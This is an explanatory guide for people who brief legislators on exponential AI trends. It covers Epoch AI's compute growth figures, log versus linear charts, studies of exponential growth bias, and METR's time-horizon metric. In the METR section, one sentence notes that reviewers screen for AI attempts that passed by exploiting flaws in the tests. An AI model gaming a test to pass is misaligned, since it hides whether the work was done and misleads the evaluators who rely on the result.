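# Explaining exponential AI trends to legislators and other non-experts

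## Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic axes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the largest language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026. People who brief legislators on AI usually explain this kind of growth with a growth rate, a doubling time or a chart with a logarithmic axis. These can give very different impressions of the same trend.

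Two nonprofits publish well-known charts of this kind. Epoch AI, a research institute founded in 2021, maintains public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. METR tests AI models and estimates the length of the tasks they can complete.

### One growth rate in three units

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period. The growth need not be fast. A bank balance at 2 percent annual interest grows exponentially, and takes 35 years to double. The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, and it gives a convenient formula:

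N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the starting amount, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time, in the same unit as t. After one doubling time the amount is twice N₀, after two it is four times N₀, and after ten it is 1,024 times N₀.

A frontier model is one of the most capable or most compute-intensive models at the time of its release. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. To convert that into a doubling time, set 2^(1/T) equal to 5 and solve for T:

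T = log 2 / log 5 = 0.301 / 0.699 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months

The same trend can also be expressed in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. The number of OOMs per year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so the trend is about 0.7 OOMs a year. Epoch AI's dashboard lets users switch between these units. "Five times a year," "doubling every 5.2 months" and "0.7 OOMs a year" all describe the same growth rate, but a listener who sees two of them on different slides may well think they are separate claims.

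Percentages are also easy to misread. Growth by a factor of 5 is an increase of 400 percent, not 500, because the original amount is not part of the increase.

OOMs are awkward to say aloud but useful for checking figures. A 10,000-fold increase is four OOMs, which takes about 5.7 years at 0.7 OOM a year, and that fits a trend that began in 2020. OOMs also make it easy to combine growth rates, because multiplying growth factors means adding their OOMs. Epoch AI estimates that training cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year (0.54 OOM) and AI chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year (0.17 OOM). These add up to about 0.7 OOM a year, the growth rate of training compute. The match is rough, because the chip figure starts only in 2023, but it suggests that most of the growth came from developers spending more money.

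The formula can be tried on real models. OpenAI released GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, in late May 2020 and GPT-4 about 34 months later, in March 2023. At 5.2 months per doubling, training compute would double about 6.5 times over that period, a 90-fold increase to roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI did this calculation in a 2024 analysis and compared the result with its own estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate falls between this result and the 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the formula gives for fourfold growth a year.

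That gap between 4 and 5 is within the uncertainty of the trend. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval (a range expressing an estimate's statistical uncertainty, given the method used) of 4 to 6 times a year. Those limits correspond to doubling times of 6 months and 4.6 months, which sound similar but compound over five years to about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold growth.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

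On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 9 to 10. Training compute does not fit well on such an axis. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On a linear chart one meter tall with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3 would sit 0.6 millimeters above the bottom.

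On a logarithmic (log) axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. The steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are all the same length, and the axis has no zero. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year climbs the same distance every year, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of the line shows the growth rate. If the gridlines mark factors of ten, Epoch AI's training-compute trend climbs 0.7 of the way from one gridline to the next each year. Two parallel lines have the same growth rate, even if one quantity is a thousand times larger than the other.

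On a logarithmic axis, a bend in the line means that the growth rate changed, which is easy to confuse with a change in the amount. Suppose a quantity goes from 1 to 5, 25 and 125, and then only triples, to 375. The line bends downward at the last step because growth has slowed from a factor of 5 to a factor of 3. But that step added 250, twice the previous total, and on a linear axis it is the steepest part of the curve.

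Training compute has a real bend of this sort. Epoch AI tracked the ten largest language models at each date and found that growth slowed around mid-2020 to about 5 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.1 to 7.3. It tentatively attributes the slowdown to language models starting out small compared with other AI systems, catching up with the largest of them around the time of GPT-3, and then growing at the pace of the field. A presenter who drew one straight line from 2017 to 2024 would get a rate of nearly 10 times a year, about double the recent one.

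### Why an exponential has no knee

Pure exponential growth has no "knee," the term people often use for the point where a nearly flat line seems to turn sharply upward. If a quantity grows fivefold each year, its value one year before the end of the chart is always 20 percent of the latest value. Two years before the end it is 4 percent, and three years before, 0.8 percent. On a linear axis that runs from zero to the latest value, the final year's growth therefore takes up four-fifths of the height, no matter which year the chart ends.

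If a presenter cuts a chart that ends in 2026 back to 2023 and rescales the vertical axis to the new maximum, the bend reappears near the new right-hand edge. Its position depends only on the growth rate and the chart's proportions. On a square chart that covers six years of growth at 5 times a year, the curve becomes steeper than 45 degrees about 17 months before the end, whether the chart ends in 2020, 2023 or 2026. A presenter could have pointed to the bend in any of those years and said that growth had just taken off, even though the growth rate had not changed.

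The growth rate can rise, and on a log axis this appears as a line that curves upward. The bend on a linear chart is not evidence of this.

### What Epoch AI's compute chart plots

Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its model database, covers 3,731 models and counts 138 of them as frontier models, meaning they were in the top five by training compute when they came out. The 2024 analysis used the top ten, and found that the growth rate was fairly stable for any cut-off from one model to twenty. Other choices affect the rate more. For frontier models of all types, that analysis estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018, but by 3.3 if it included two versions of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that used an unusual amount of compute for its time.

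Only 38 percent of the entries in the database have a compute figure, so a chart of compute can show only those. Developers published some of these figures, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how staff work out the others from what developers have disclosed. If staff know the model's size and its training data, they count operations. For a standard language model, the count is about 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data × the number of passes over that data. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and a utilization rate, which is typically 30 to 50 percent because chips in large training runs fall well short of their peak speed.

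Both calculations are possible for Meta's Llama 2 70B. The model has 70 billion parameters and made one pass over 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The results differ by about 9 percent.

Many leading developers disclose far less. When details are too sparse for either calculation, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It used this method to estimate the compute for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labeled the result low-precision. Because such estimates are based on benchmark scores, they cannot serve as evidence that more compute produces better scores, and Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude them when studying how scores vary with compute.

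Each record has a confidence grade. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is graded "Speculative". A factor of 31 is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or two years of growth at the current rate, so a speculative dot could belong two years later or earlier on the trend line. Epoch AI marks these dots with a small question mark, which is easily lost when someone copies the chart onto a slide.

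The slope is more reliable than the individual data points because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Errors in the same direction would distort it more, but even if the estimates had drifted from accurate in 2020 to three times too high in 2026, the true growth rate would still be about 4.2 times a year.

The 10,000-fold figure describes the rise of the trend line, so a briefer who illustrates the trend with two famous models can expect somewhat different numbers. For example, training compute grew about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in just over five years, or 4.3-fold a year.

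Most importantly, the chart shows compute, which is an input. Epoch AI has called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, but ranking models by compute can still put them in the wrong order of ability. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, but GPT-5 was much stronger on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring 150 against 138.

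### Other quantities, other rates

"AI is growing exponentially" conveys very little unless the speaker names a quantity and a period. The rates below all come from Epoch AI's dashboard, and the last column is calculated from them, assuming each rate stays constant.

| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | OOM per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.7 | about 3,100-fold |
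| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | about 98-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | about 7-fold |

All of these are exponential trends, and over five years the fastest outgrows the slowest by a factor of more than 400.

A single rate can also hide uneven growth. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The 49 percent is an average over both periods, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, and describes neither well. Short periods can also produce very high rates. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) had recently been doubling about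 every month. At that pace, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so it would be unwise to quote this as an annual rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what models can do, and has a different shape altogether. It combines scores from many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, because any single benchmark stops being informative once models score near 100 percent. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

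expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, an increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25 to 72 percent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks with a flatter curve, the same increase raises it from 39 to 59 percent.

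The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This growth is linear, meaning that the score rises by the same number of points each year, so it has no doubling time. Percentages of an ECI score are also meaningless, because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing two models as reference points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the same progress would look like a much larger percentage gain.

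AI's effects, and even its other measured abilities, may not grow linearly when scores on this scale do. When the index launched, Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task AI models can handle. If that still held, 14 points a year would be nearly three doublings a year.

The index can show a change of pace. Models without step-by-step reasoning had advanced by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI's fit to data from September 2026, so the frontier has since moved more than twice as fast. The date of the change depends on the analysis, and an earlier Epoch AI fit put it in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, all except WeirdML. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models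 intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

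## Choosing a log chart, a linear chart or words

A briefer can present the same growth as a line on a logarithmic (log) chart, a curve on a linear chart, a sentence or a table. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge exponential growth, and COVID-19 prompted a new round of experiments in 2020. Most of the experiments found large errors, and how the growth was presented affected the size and direction of the errors.

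### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast an exponentially growing quantity will increase. In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarized the results and gave the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so after five more years it will reach 22,026.

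Most people expect far less. Their answers in the 1975 experiment fit a simple rule:

factor people apply each year = α × (true yearly factor)^β

Someone with perfect intuition would have α = 1 and β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α was usually 1 or slightly more. With α at 1, a person who sees the numbers multiplies by 1.22 each year and arrives at about 400, while a person who sees the graph arrives at about 180. Asking participants to estimate one year at a time did not help, because they applied the same small factor at every step.

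In a follow-up experiment, Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series instead of rising ones. The bias shrank considerably, and about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. A slide can show some AI trends as falling series too. For example, if chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, the price of a given amount of performance falls by a third each year.

In the other experiment, reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same growth as three, five or seven numbers. Those who saw three made the best predictions, though still very poor ones. For a series that rises from 3 to 148 and should continue to about 8,100, the fitted equations give a typical answer of about 780 with three numbers and 320 with seven. The students who saw three numbers were no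 more sensitive to the growth rate, but the bigger jumps between numbers made them more willing to name a big number.

People make the same mistake about the recent past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked participants to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent.

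### Percentages and doubling times

Wording can reduce the bias. In March 2020, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele gave 227 Swiss university students a scenario in which a country has 974 cases of an infectious disease, and asked how many it would have in 30 days. One group read a daily growth rate in percent and the other read the equivalent doubling time. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report these median answers:

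| Question | Correct answer | Median, given percentages | Median, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9 percent a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26 percent a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing from the faster rate to the slower | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Doubling times helped in every case, but at the faster rate two-thirds of the students who read them still answered too low. The last question is the closest to the one a legislator faces, because policies usually change a growth rate rather than stop growth. It also produced the worst answers, with many students giving a smaller number than their answers to the first two questions implied.

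Knowing about the bias did not eliminate it. More than 80 percent of the students in each group thought that most other participants had underestimated the faster growth.

Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which estimates a doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. The rule works for growth of 9 percent a day, where it gives 8 days, but it fails at the rates common in AI. Training compute grows by 400 percent a year, for which the rule gives a doubling time of 2.2 months instead of the correct 5.2 months. The experiment also did not test "five times a year," the wording that AI briefings often use. That wording may work better than a percentage because it states the multiplication directly, but this is a guess.

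### Experiments with log and linear charts

Log charts can confuse people badly. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a chart of total COVID-19 deaths in the United States, about half with a linear axis and half with a log axis. When asked in which of two successive periods deaths had increased more, 84 percent of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41 percent of the log group. On a similar question about an imaginary disease, the regression results imply that 92 percent of the linear group and 10 percent of the log group were right. The log group did much worse than guessing, which suggests that people compared the heights of two steps on the chart, as they would on a linear axis, and so picked the wrong one.

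Specialists also struggle with log charts. A 2018 study by Menge and colleagues found that professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) describes this study, reviews the conflicting research and reports a new experiment.

The results for prediction are less consistent. Romano and colleagues asked people to predict the number of deaths one week ahead. The linear group predicted 63,429 on average and the log group 71,250. The actual number was 54,256. William Ryan and Ellen Evers also found less accurate predictions with log charts. They reported this in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, an early version of their 2021 paper, *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*.

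But Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, got the opposite result. They explained log scales to 122 volunteers, showed them 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. At the slowest of five growth rates, predictions from log charts were close to correct, while those from linear charts were too low. For faster outbreaks, predictions were too low on both kinds of chart. The underestimates were worst on linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000, far above the data, which flattened the curve against the bottom. Changing the range of a log axis did not have this effect.

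Melnik-Leroy and colleagues propose that log charts are worse for reading values and better for seeing where a trend is going. They tested this on 95 Lithuanian students of foreign languages or computer science, using imaginary COVID-19 curves for three countries:

| Task | Correct with linear chart | Correct with log chart |
|---|---|---|
| Read one value | 86% | 42% |
| Identify the period with the larger increase | 95% | 42% |
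| Judge how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Decide which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

Asked for an actual number a few days ahead, students underestimated it with the linear chart and overestimated it with the log chart.

The proposal explains much of the conflict, but not why Romano's log group also predicted worse. The chart's labels probably contributed to that. A reader of the team's blog post pointed out that the log chart had no label between 10,000 and 100,000, where the correct answer lay. The point halfway between those labels stands for about 32,000, but someone who reads the axis as linear will take it for 55,000. The Lithuanian students made the same mistake when they read 500 at a point that stood for 300. So someone who understands the growth rate can still make a high prediction from a log chart by misreading the axis.

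The choice of chart also depends on how fast the data grow and for how long. A person can extend a linear curve by eye without much error over a short period of fairly slow growth, but not over many doublings. US deaths rose by 39 percent in the week that Romano's participants had to predict, and both groups guessed too high. Hutzler's imaginary outbreaks, by contrast, were still growing by at least 22 percent a day on day 30. Replying to comments, Romano and colleagues acknowledged that log charts might do better with other questions or a different design.

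A short lesson can help at least some people read a log chart. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed students two slides about the chart they had seen and then repeated the questions. Among those with log charts, correct readings of a single value rose from 35 to 89 percent for computer science students but only from 50 to 58 percent for language students. The slides may not explain all of the improvement, because the second set of charts also had more gridlines and labels and the students were answering the questions for the second time.

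### Does the choice of chart change policy views?

Romano and colleagues report that the choice of chart affects people's attitudes. For example, people who saw the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer. However, when the two groups were compared without adjustment, none of the four differences in policy views or intended behavior was statistically significant, and the difference in worry was borderline. The policy differences appeared only after the team adjusted for other variables, including answers to the comprehension questions. The type of chart had strongly affected those answers, and adjusting for a variable that the treatment changed can create differences that the treatment did not cause.

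Ryan and Evers found that people who saw log charts considered COVID-19 less dangerous and were less willing to support policies against it. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them.

In Canada, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) found no such effect in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*. They surveyed 2,500 people in early April 2020 and showed each a linear chart, a log chart or no chart. Support for staying at home was essentially the same in all three groups, and so were expectations of when people could return to work. More than half of the respondents rated their support for the policy 10 out of 10, which left little room for a chart to raise it. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or had seen plenty of both kinds of chart.

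The effect of log axes on comprehension is therefore much better established than any effect on policy views.

### From COVID-19 to AI, and from the public to legislators

The comprehension errors should carry over to AI, because they come from reading the axis and doing the arithmetic. Schonger and Sele's faster outbreak doubled ten times in 30 days. At its current pace, training compute doubles ten times in a little over four years, so a legislator thinking that far ahead has to do the same multiplication.

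The findings about attitudes are harder to apply to AI. Everyone knows what a death is, but few people have any feeling for 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most have heard far less about training compute than Canadians had heard about COVID-19 by April 2020. A chart might therefore influence them more, or it might mean nothing to them.

Hutzler and colleagues cite the 1975 experiment as showing that political decision makers, like laypeople, grossly underestimate exponential growth. Schonger and Sele excluded students of science and mathematics and recruited many from law and medicine, whom they describe as people who might one day hold elected office. Mathematical training may offer some protection, but the findings conflict. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues note that it made no difference in the 1975 experiment, whereas *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione,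 Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), an experiment with 521 people, found that those who knew more mathematics underestimated growth less.

Unlike survey participants, legislators have staff and can ask questions, but people do not always know that they need to ask. In Romano's experiment, the group that saw a log chart was about as confident in its answers as the group that saw a linear chart.

Officials and legislators heard about exponential growth long before the current interest in AI. In *The Essential Exponential!*, the physicist Albert Bartlett recalls giving a talk on its arithmetic to the Colorado Legislature in 1970, when it was holding hearings on population. Fifty years later, the governments of Ontario and British Columbia used log charts in press conferences on COVID-19, according to Sevi and colleagues.

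### One trend in four forms

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 in 2020 and grows by a factor of 5 every year, about as fast as training compute for frontier language models. By 2026 it reaches 15,625.

On a log chart with a 10 cm axis from 1 to 100,000, the line climbs 14 mm every year. The viewer can see that growth was steady and can compare any two years, but the chart hides the size of the differences. If growth slowed to a factor of 3 in the final year, the line would end only 4 mm lower, though the 2026 total would be 40 percent smaller.

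On a linear chart with a 10 cm axis that ends at the 2026 value, the 2025 value is 20 mm high, 2024 is 4 mm and 2023 is less than 1 mm. The chart clearly shows how much the last year added, and the same slowdown would lower the final point from 100 mm to 60 mm. But the early years are too small to see, so viewers could not tell if the quantity had stood still from 2020 to 2022. Many viewers will also see a "knee" around 2025, although the growth rate never changed.

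In words, the trend is "doubling about every five months since 2020." A legislator can remember this and repeat it to a colleague, but it doesn't give the total growth or show changes in pace. Small rounding errors in the doubling time also compound. Doubling exactly every five months would mean growth of about 21,600-fold by 2026, which is almost 40 percent too much.

The last form is a short table:

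| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (2020 = 1) | 1 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |

Readers don't have to interpret an axis here, and a few widely spaced numbers fit the finding of Wagenaar and Timmers. But a hurried reader may mistake the 25-fold steps for yearly ones, and 15,625 looks more exact than any estimate of AI growth can be. Epoch AI's range for growth in training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, which would put the last figure between about 4,100 and 46,700.

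### Do log axes exaggerate AI progress?

Log charts make exponential AI progress look less dramatic than linear charts do, although one complaint about them is that they exaggerate it. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a log axis and an ever-steeper curve on a linear one. Sevi and colleagues call the linear chart the more dramatic of the two, and Ryan and Evers found that log charts made a threat seem smaller.

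The complaint has more force in two other respects. People sometimes make predictions from log charts that are too high, as in the experiments by Romano's and Melnik-Leroy's teams. A log axis also gives early progress as much space as recent progress, so the rise from 1 to 5 takes up the same height as the rise from 3,125 to 15,625, even if the first had no practical importance. The presenter also controls how steep the line looks. On a 10 cm axis that covers ten factors of ten instead of five, the line in the example would climb 7 mm a year instead of 14.

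Linear growth from a low starting point flattens on a log axis, so the separate claim that linear progress looks exponential there is false. If a quantity rises from 100 to 200, 300, 400 and 500, the steps on the first log chart described above are 6.0, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.9 mm. The steps shrink because each addition of 100 is a smaller proportion of the total.

Linear and exponential growth are easy to confuse over a small range because they look almost the same on any axis. A quantity that grows from 100 to 120 in equal steps never differs by more than about half a percent from one that grows exponentially between the same values over the same period. A straight line on a log chart is therefore weak evidence of exponential growth unless the quantity has doubled at least a few times.

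### Choosing a form for a briefing

A briefer should start with the question that the legislator has to answer:

| Question | Form |
|---|---|
| Is growth speeding up or slowing down? | Log chart |
| How much has been added since the last law or hearing? | Linear chart, or the two amounts in words |
| How fast is it growing? | Doubling time, followed by the total growth over a stated period |
| What would a slower rate change? | Short table with a column for each rate |

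For the last question, the briefer should do the arithmetic in advance, because intuition failed worst here in Schonger and Sele's experiment. Over four years, something that grows 5-fold a year increases 625-fold, and something that grows 3-fold a year increases 81-fold. Lowering the yearly growth factor from 5 to 3, a 40 percent cut, therefore reduces the final amount by 87 percent.

A log chart's axis needs a label in words, such as "each thick line is ten times the one below." It also needs numbers between the powers of ten, such as 20 and 50, because people misread values there. The presenter can then explain one step aloud: "This centimeter shows growth from 10 to about 30, and the same distance up here shows growth from 1,000 to about 3,000."

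Where there is room, a linear chart of the same data and years should go beside the log chart. Ryan and Evers recommend this pairing. Romano and colleagues considered testing it but expected people to rely on the linear chart. The presenter should therefore point to the same year on both charts and explain why it looks so different.

A good test before the briefing is to show the slide to someone outside the field and ask in which of two years the quantity increased more. Most people who saw a log chart got that question wrong, and asking them whether the chart was clear would not have revealed the mistake.

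## What METR's time-horizon chart measures

Each point on METR's time-horizon chart represents one AI model. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date, and the vertical axis, which is logarithmic, shows its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart helped spur calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from US Senator Bernie Sanders.

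### From timed tasks to a point on the chart

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. A later version of the task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.

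To get these times, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and records how long they take. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29 percent of the tasks in version 1.1, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate.

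The model then attempts each task six to eight times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from nearly 100 percent success on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

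Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's probability of success is 50%, so h is its 50% time horizon. METR plots h against the model's release date.

A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the original paper, but completed several tasks that took people more than four hours.

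### Success rates other than 50 percent

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p. A March 2026 note by METR has the formula:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours, about METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and β is 0.6. For 80 percent success, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power of 1/0.6 is 0.099. Multiplying by 12 hours gives an 80 percent horizon of about 1.2 hours. A briefer could truthfully describe this model with either the 12-hour or the 1.2-hour horizon, which differ by a factor of ten.

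The curve also gives the success rate at each length:

| Task length for a human expert | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

This model would still fail almost one in five of the one-hour tasks. Its success rate also does not drop suddenly past the horizon, so it would complete some longer tasks. Both parts of the claim that "it can do 12-hour tasks but not longer ones" are therefore wrong.

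The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on β. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, because the curves were steeper than in this example.

The formula also gives numbers that the data cannot support, such as a horizon of about 20 seconds for 99 percent success. One of the original paper's main authors explained in a January 2026 METR note that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero.

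### Common misreadings

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that hosts the chart, explains that the hours describe the difficulty of the task and that AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can work unattended for two hours, though many people read it that way.

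The chart's time horizon is for software tasks and does not cover all kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the length of the horizon varied widely. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The software tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which most jobs lack.

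The human in the comparison is also less productive than an experienced employee. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve some real issues from METR's own code as the staff who maintained that code.

A task shorter than the horizon may still be unsafe to delegate, and assuming otherwise is the most consequential misreading for policy. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, especially if errors are serious and hard to spot. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, where retrying would not have helped, and had mixed results on the rest.

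### A wide interval that looks narrow

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval by resampling, in which a program repeatedly draws random sets of tasks and attempts from the data and fits the curve again each time. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results.

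The interval's upper limit is more than 11 times its lower limit. On a log axis 10 cm tall that runs from one second to 100 hours, the error bar would be 19 mm long, with 11 mm above the point and 8 mm below it. On a linear axis of the same height from 0 to 24 hours, it would be 77 mm long. The linear chart would also show how lopsided the interval is, since it extends almost 16 hours above the estimate but only 3 hours below.

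The January note says the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. But a briefer should not treat a 10 or 20 percent lead as meaningful.

The problem grew as models' time horizons approached the length of the suite's longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, although no task in the suite was longer than about 30 hours. Small choices in the analysis also changed the estimate. When METR left out the public tasks, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR instead changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.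 In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis question what the measure means. A task that takes a person a long time is not necessarily hard for a machine. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes minutes, but a pocket calculator does it instantly.

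In METR's original paper, tasks that took people longer were generally harder for models. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in models' average success rates. But METR found only a weak relationship on tasks that involved understanding video, and OpenAI found none between the price of freelance programming jobs and models' success at them. The horizon is therefore a useful measure only where someone has checked that human time predicts models' success.

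Even where it does, equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. Their curves were better than METR's at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting.

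Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. They also scored each model's general ability without converting task difficulty into human time, and after rescaling, the scores almost matched METR's published horizons. So the chart seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are off.

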